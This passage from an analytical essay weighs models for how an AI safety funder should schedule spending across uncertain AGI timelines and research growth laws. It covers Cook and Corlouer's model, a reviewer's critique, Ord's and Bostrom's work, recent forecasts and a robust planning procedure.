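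These gains are relative, so a 39 percent improvement would raise a 20 percent chance of success to about 28 percent. When AGI is far off and safety is hard, the spending schedule hardly matters, because the success curve is so flat and the field is so low on it that no affordable schedule would raise the chance of success much.

The spending rates are surprisingly high compared with the formula for a known AGI date. With research depreciating by 3 percent a year and money growing by 8.5 to 20 percent, that formula implies saving almost everything. The main difference is that AGI may arrive early in all of these cases, even when its median date is 2050. The discount rate also favors early spending. About half of the recommended spending goes to influence, which becomes more expensive as competition increases.

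The amount of money mattered more than its timing. Cutting the default $4 billion to a tenth lowered the discounted chance of success from 32 to 9 percent, while increasing the default tenfold raised it to 67 percent. Richer funders should spend a larger share of their capital early because they can quickly reach the steep part of the success curve, while poorer funders should save until they can afford to reach it.

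In their model, Cook and Corlouer found only occasional cases where a funder who expects AGI soon should save in case it arrives late. In one such case, the chance of success was 0.1 percent if AGI arrived that year, but a few decades of work could raise it steeply. The discount rate was also low, and research could largely substitute for influence. Spending quickly despite a median AGI forecast of 2050 made sense when research was a poor substitute for influence and influence was about to become expensive or depreciate quickly.

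In November 2022 Cook added a simulation that varied nearly all the inputs at once. The best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6 percent of capital a year. When the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year before then and 6 percent afterward. Cook called the results preliminary because the simulation used few samples. They are still a better guide for an uncertain funder than the 35 percent rate, which is right only if AGI is near and safety is hard.

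### Criticism and a follow-up

One of an early reviewer's two main objections was that the model suits only a funder who controls the entire AI safety budget. A funder who controls part of it has to predict how others will respond, which makes the problem a game. For example, if one funder spends quickly, others may decide to save, and the total may change very little. The reviewer's own model treated spending as a game and reached different conclusions. Cook replied that safety funders have similar enough goals for the single-funder assumption to work, but accepted that the assumption fit the project's original subject better, which was a narrower kind of AI risk with essentially one large funder.

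The other objection was that some errors were large enough to make the numerical conclusions unreliable. The reviewer's main example was the optional "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can spend part of its remaining money. The model gives research spending an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. As with changing β, the effect of changing this exponent depends on the unit of money. For a budget of $100 million a year, spending after the alarm is 32 percent as productive as before it if the user counts in millions of dollars, 1 percent if in dollars, and 178 percent if in billions.

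Cook replied that the main results did not use the fire alarm, and that counting in millions avoided the worst of the problem. A later version would probably keep one exponent and multiply the output by a constant, which would solve it. The error therefore does not affect the table of recommendations, but it does affect the published result that being able to spend 10 percent of the money over the last six months would raise the chance of success by 36 percent.

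Readers also doubted that funders could find enough good projects. The model assumes that there is always another project to fund, though a somewhat worse one. One reader suggested that a sudden rise in spending could do harm by making funders look wasteful. Both problems are worse for a plan that starts by spending 25 percent of capital a year because λ is set to 0.2, though neither depends on the growth law.

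Cook then used the model to calculate the value of better information about AGI timelines. This information helps most when a funder is confident in the wrong date. The calculation considers two possible median dates, 2027 and 2039. If a funder goes from almost certain of 2039 to almost certain of 2027 and changes its spending to match, its chance of success rises by up to 40 percent. The opposite change raises it by about 20 percent. But a shift of less than 10 percentage points in the funder's confidence is worth almost nothing, and even a move from 40 to 60 percent is worth very little.

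There is no similar calculation for the growth law. One would be useful, because a modeler who assumes exponential appreciation without noticing is also confident and possibly wrong.

### Does the plan matter if outsiders do most of the work?

Cook and Corlouer reasoned that a funder's own schedule does not matter if there is a lot of outside research. In the earlier example with an S-shaped curve, a moderate amount of outside research instead made the funder's work more valuable. What counts as moderate depends on when AGI arrives. The next table uses this section's success curve to show how many percentage points a funder who buys 5 units a year adds to the chance of success.

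| Outside research | AGI in year 5 | AGI in year 10 | AGI in year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| 10 units a year | 3 | 15 | 24 |
| 30 units a year | 11 | 7 | 0 |

With 30 outside units a year, the claim is right if AGI arrives in year 25, because the field will have solved the problem long before then. If AGI arrives in year 5, the same outside research makes the funder's work about nine times as valuable as it would be without outside research. By then the field has reached 250 units, and the funder's 25 units help at the steepest part of the curve.

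The claim therefore holds only if outsiders are likely to finish before AGI arrives. Otherwise, a lot of outside research makes the schedule matter more, because the funder should spend mostly in the years before outsiders finish. The funder's work is most valuable when the field would have close to an even chance of success without it.

The table also treats all research as interchangeable. Outsiders could produce 30 units a year on making language models reliable and almost nothing on detecting deception. If success requires both, the field is much further from finishing than it looks from the total. In that case, a funder who works on the neglected part is closer to the situation in the first row.

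### What other models recommend

An earlier, simpler model of AI safety spending does not include appreciation. Once a decade, the funder decides how much to spend, without knowing either the date of AGI or how much research will be enough. The funder also values any money left after AGI arrives. If the median date for AGI is 2050, spending peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the funder spends 5 percent a year in the first decade. If it is a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year. An earlier draft that gave leftover money no value recommended much higher spending, so part of the difference in recommended spending between this model and Cook and Corlouer's comes from what counts as a benefit in each.

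The model's author later applied it to labor instead of money. If recruiting and training make the workforce grow by 20 percent a year and the median date for AGI is 2050, nearly everyone should recruit and train for the first three decades, and direct research should start only around the median date. The results are similar in Cook and Corlouer's second model, where at most about 3 percent of the growing stock goes to direct work each year for medians of 2040 and 2050, and 5 to 10 percent for a median of 2030.

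These results suggest that if people multiply and findings go stale, the funder should pay for people early and findings late. Under a model that combines both into a single stock with a growth rate λ of 0.1, the funder would buy both early.

Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the 2014 essay discussed earlier, reached much the same division without an explicit model: recruit early and do specific research later. He also gives three other reasons to work sooner:

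- Changing direction helps more the earlier it happens.
- Training and better organization pay off for longer.
- Some research has serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before.

Serial depth is a serious problem for plans that save most of their money. In the 25-year plan with λ at −0.03, 57 percent of spending happens in the last five years. If the work needs five stages of three years each, that money arrives too late for most of the work. Ord was least certain about this factor, and noted that business examples suggest delays of a couple of years at most.

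A later analysis compared how much people could achieve if full automation of AI research arrived in 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concluded that experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on 2027, but that funders should give more weight to dates around 2035. Turning money into organizations and trained staff takes time. Money can also buy a lot of research if AI systems are good enough to do it but not yet dangerous. By 2045, governments and other donors may have already funded most of the best opportunities.

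Nick Bostrom's 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers when to launch superintelligence rather than when to spend. Its simplest models assume that safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Safety knowledge then grows linearly rather than exponentially when measured in Gan's unit, in which an increase of ln 2 halves the hazard. For example, a 10 percent yearly reduction in risk corresponds to a gain of 0.105 units each year.

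In the model, waiting lowers the risk, but people die of other causes during the delay, and only the interests of people alive now count. If the initial risk is 50 percent, the best delay without discounting is zero when progress is 1 percent a year, 9.4 years at 10 percent, 3.9 years at 50 percent and 1.7 years at 90 percent. Waiting is most worthwhile at a middling rate of progress, because it achieves little when progress is very slow and need not last long when progress is very fast. A funder's work is most valuable with a middling amount of outside research for much the same reason.

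Bostrom then lets the rate at which risk falls change over time. Once a system capable of AGI exists, researchers can study it directly, so in most scenarios risk falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for five more years, and 2 percent after that. Risk falls by 48 percent in the first 16 months, which would take about six years at a steady 10 percent a year. For an initial risk of 50 percent, it is often best to pause for about 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends.

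In both versions, safety improves with time whether or not anyone pays for it, so a funder cannot use them to set a budget. But if so much of the progress comes after the system exists, the funder may want to keep money for that period. Cook and Corlouer assume instead that money can hardly speed up research at the last minute. They set an exponent of 0.05 for research after the fire alarm because they expected that only a few people with access to the system could contribute. The choice between these assumptions probably depends on whether outside groups will have access to the system and enough trustworthy AI labor.

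### What counts as a long timeline in late 2026

Forecasts of the time until AGI have shortened a great deal since 2022. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

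Others expect a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, whose estimates of returns to research appeared earlier. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 percent chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20 percent. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

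The longest forecasts come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would exist by 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI had to outperform 90 percent of the professionals in every professional occupation at nearly all of their nonphysical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Most of the panel also had to agree that it existed.

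Recent events are a reason to give the later dates less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The survey itself provides a small example, since experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Still, underestimating 18 months of progress does not show how wrong a forecast for 2050 is.

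A median of 2040 or later is a long timeline today. In 2022, the longest of Cook and Corlouer's three cases had a median of 2050, which was 28 years away, while 2040 is now 14 years away. The shorter period makes exponential appreciation less damaging, though still harmful. At λ = 0.1, the carry-forward multiplier is 4 over 14 years, compared with 16 over 28 years.

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that planners should not choose between short and long timelines, because informed people disagree so much. In March 2026, his median date for AI that transforms the world was 2038, but his 80 percent interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. He gave about a one in five chance that it would arrive within five years. A constant yearly chance of 4.5 percent gives the same five-year probability, and the formula for an unknown date then gives the starting rate of 5.6 percent calculated above.

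Given the same one in five chance, a project that takes five years to pay off keeps about 80 percent of its value. Ord therefore thinks that people working on AI risk probably neglect slow projects such as founding a research field, although he also thinks direct safety work is more neglected now than it will be later. He expects a late AGI to arrive in a very different world, perhaps with different leading companies and methods. Planners therefore have reason to assume that research tied to today's systems depreciates faster than general skills.

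### Choosing a plan that survives several growth laws

Since a funder cannot determine the growth law or the date of AGI, it can look for a plan that does reasonably well under all plausible combinations of the two. The table compares three plans that each spend all the money over 25 years, with the same interest rate and spending exponent as before. Each figure is the amount of research the funder's money produces, as a percentage of the most any plan could have produced in that case.

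| Plan | Starting rate | λ = −0.03, AGI in year 25 | λ = 0, AGI in year 25 | λ = 0.1, AGI in year 25 | λ = −0.03, AGI in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending rises 16 percent a year | 1.3 percent | 100 | 99 | 84 | 61 |
| Spending rises 5 percent a year | 6.0 percent | 93 | 97 | 98 | 81 |
| Spending falls 2 percent a year | 11 percent | 83 | 90 | 100 | 87 |

The middle plan is never the best, but it loses at most 7 percent if AGI arrives in year 25. Even the wrong extreme plan loses only about 17 percent, because at η = 0.3 a funder gains little by concentrating its spending in a few years. If AGI arrives early, the plan that saves the most loses 39 percent. A funder who worries mainly about λ could therefore overlook the larger loss from saving too much before an early AGI.

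The growth law still matters despite these small losses, which compare schedules under a given law. The law also determines how much total research the model predicts and whether the funder is needed at all. A model with λ at 0.1 could lead a funder to leave the field because the problem seems likely to be solved without them. Leaving is much harder to reverse than a choice of spending rate.

For a real plan, a modeler can follow the same approach in five steps:

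1. Use a full AGI timeline, with some probability on the next few years and some after 2050.
2. Run the model with depreciation only, with a separate outside inflow that levels off, and with a power law. Add exponential appreciation at 5 and 10 percent as a stress test. Keep the first year's outside research the same in every version that includes it.
3. Test each candidate plan under every version, including the plans that looked best under the others. Compare the chance of success as well as the research stock.
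4. Drop any plan that does badly in a version the funder finds believable, even if it has the best average. An average over growth laws can hide a single exponential run that dominates all the rest.
5. Commit only to the next two or three years of spending, and keep the projects that are useful under every version.

Training researchers and studying how to check safety results are both likely to pass the last test. A large set of findings about one current model would probably pass only if AGI arrives soon.

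The funder should decide in advance what would change the plan. Otherwise it is easy to explain away each new piece of evidence. The most useful signs concern the inputs that move the recommendation most:

| Sign | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| The funder's probability of AGI within five years moves by more than 10 points | Recalculate the schedule; smaller changes are rarely worth the effort |
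| A large funder leaves and the field keeps growing at the same rate | Raise the forecast of outside research, and check whether the field still needs as much help |
| Outside researchers seem likely to finish a problem before AGI arrives | Move money to problems they neglect, or to the years before they finish |
| Safety teams produce more each year from the same budget because of AI | Save more, unless AGI also looks closer |
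| New work stops using results from three or four years ago | Assume faster depreciation and buy fewer findings early |
| Good projects go without funding, or weak ones get it | Raise or lower this year's spending before changing any parameter |

Some of these signs will appear together. In the same year, rapid AI progress could raise safety teams' productivity, make older results obsolete and bring AGI closer. The first two favor saving and the third favors spending, so the funder has to rerun the whole model instead of adjusting the budget for each sign separately.
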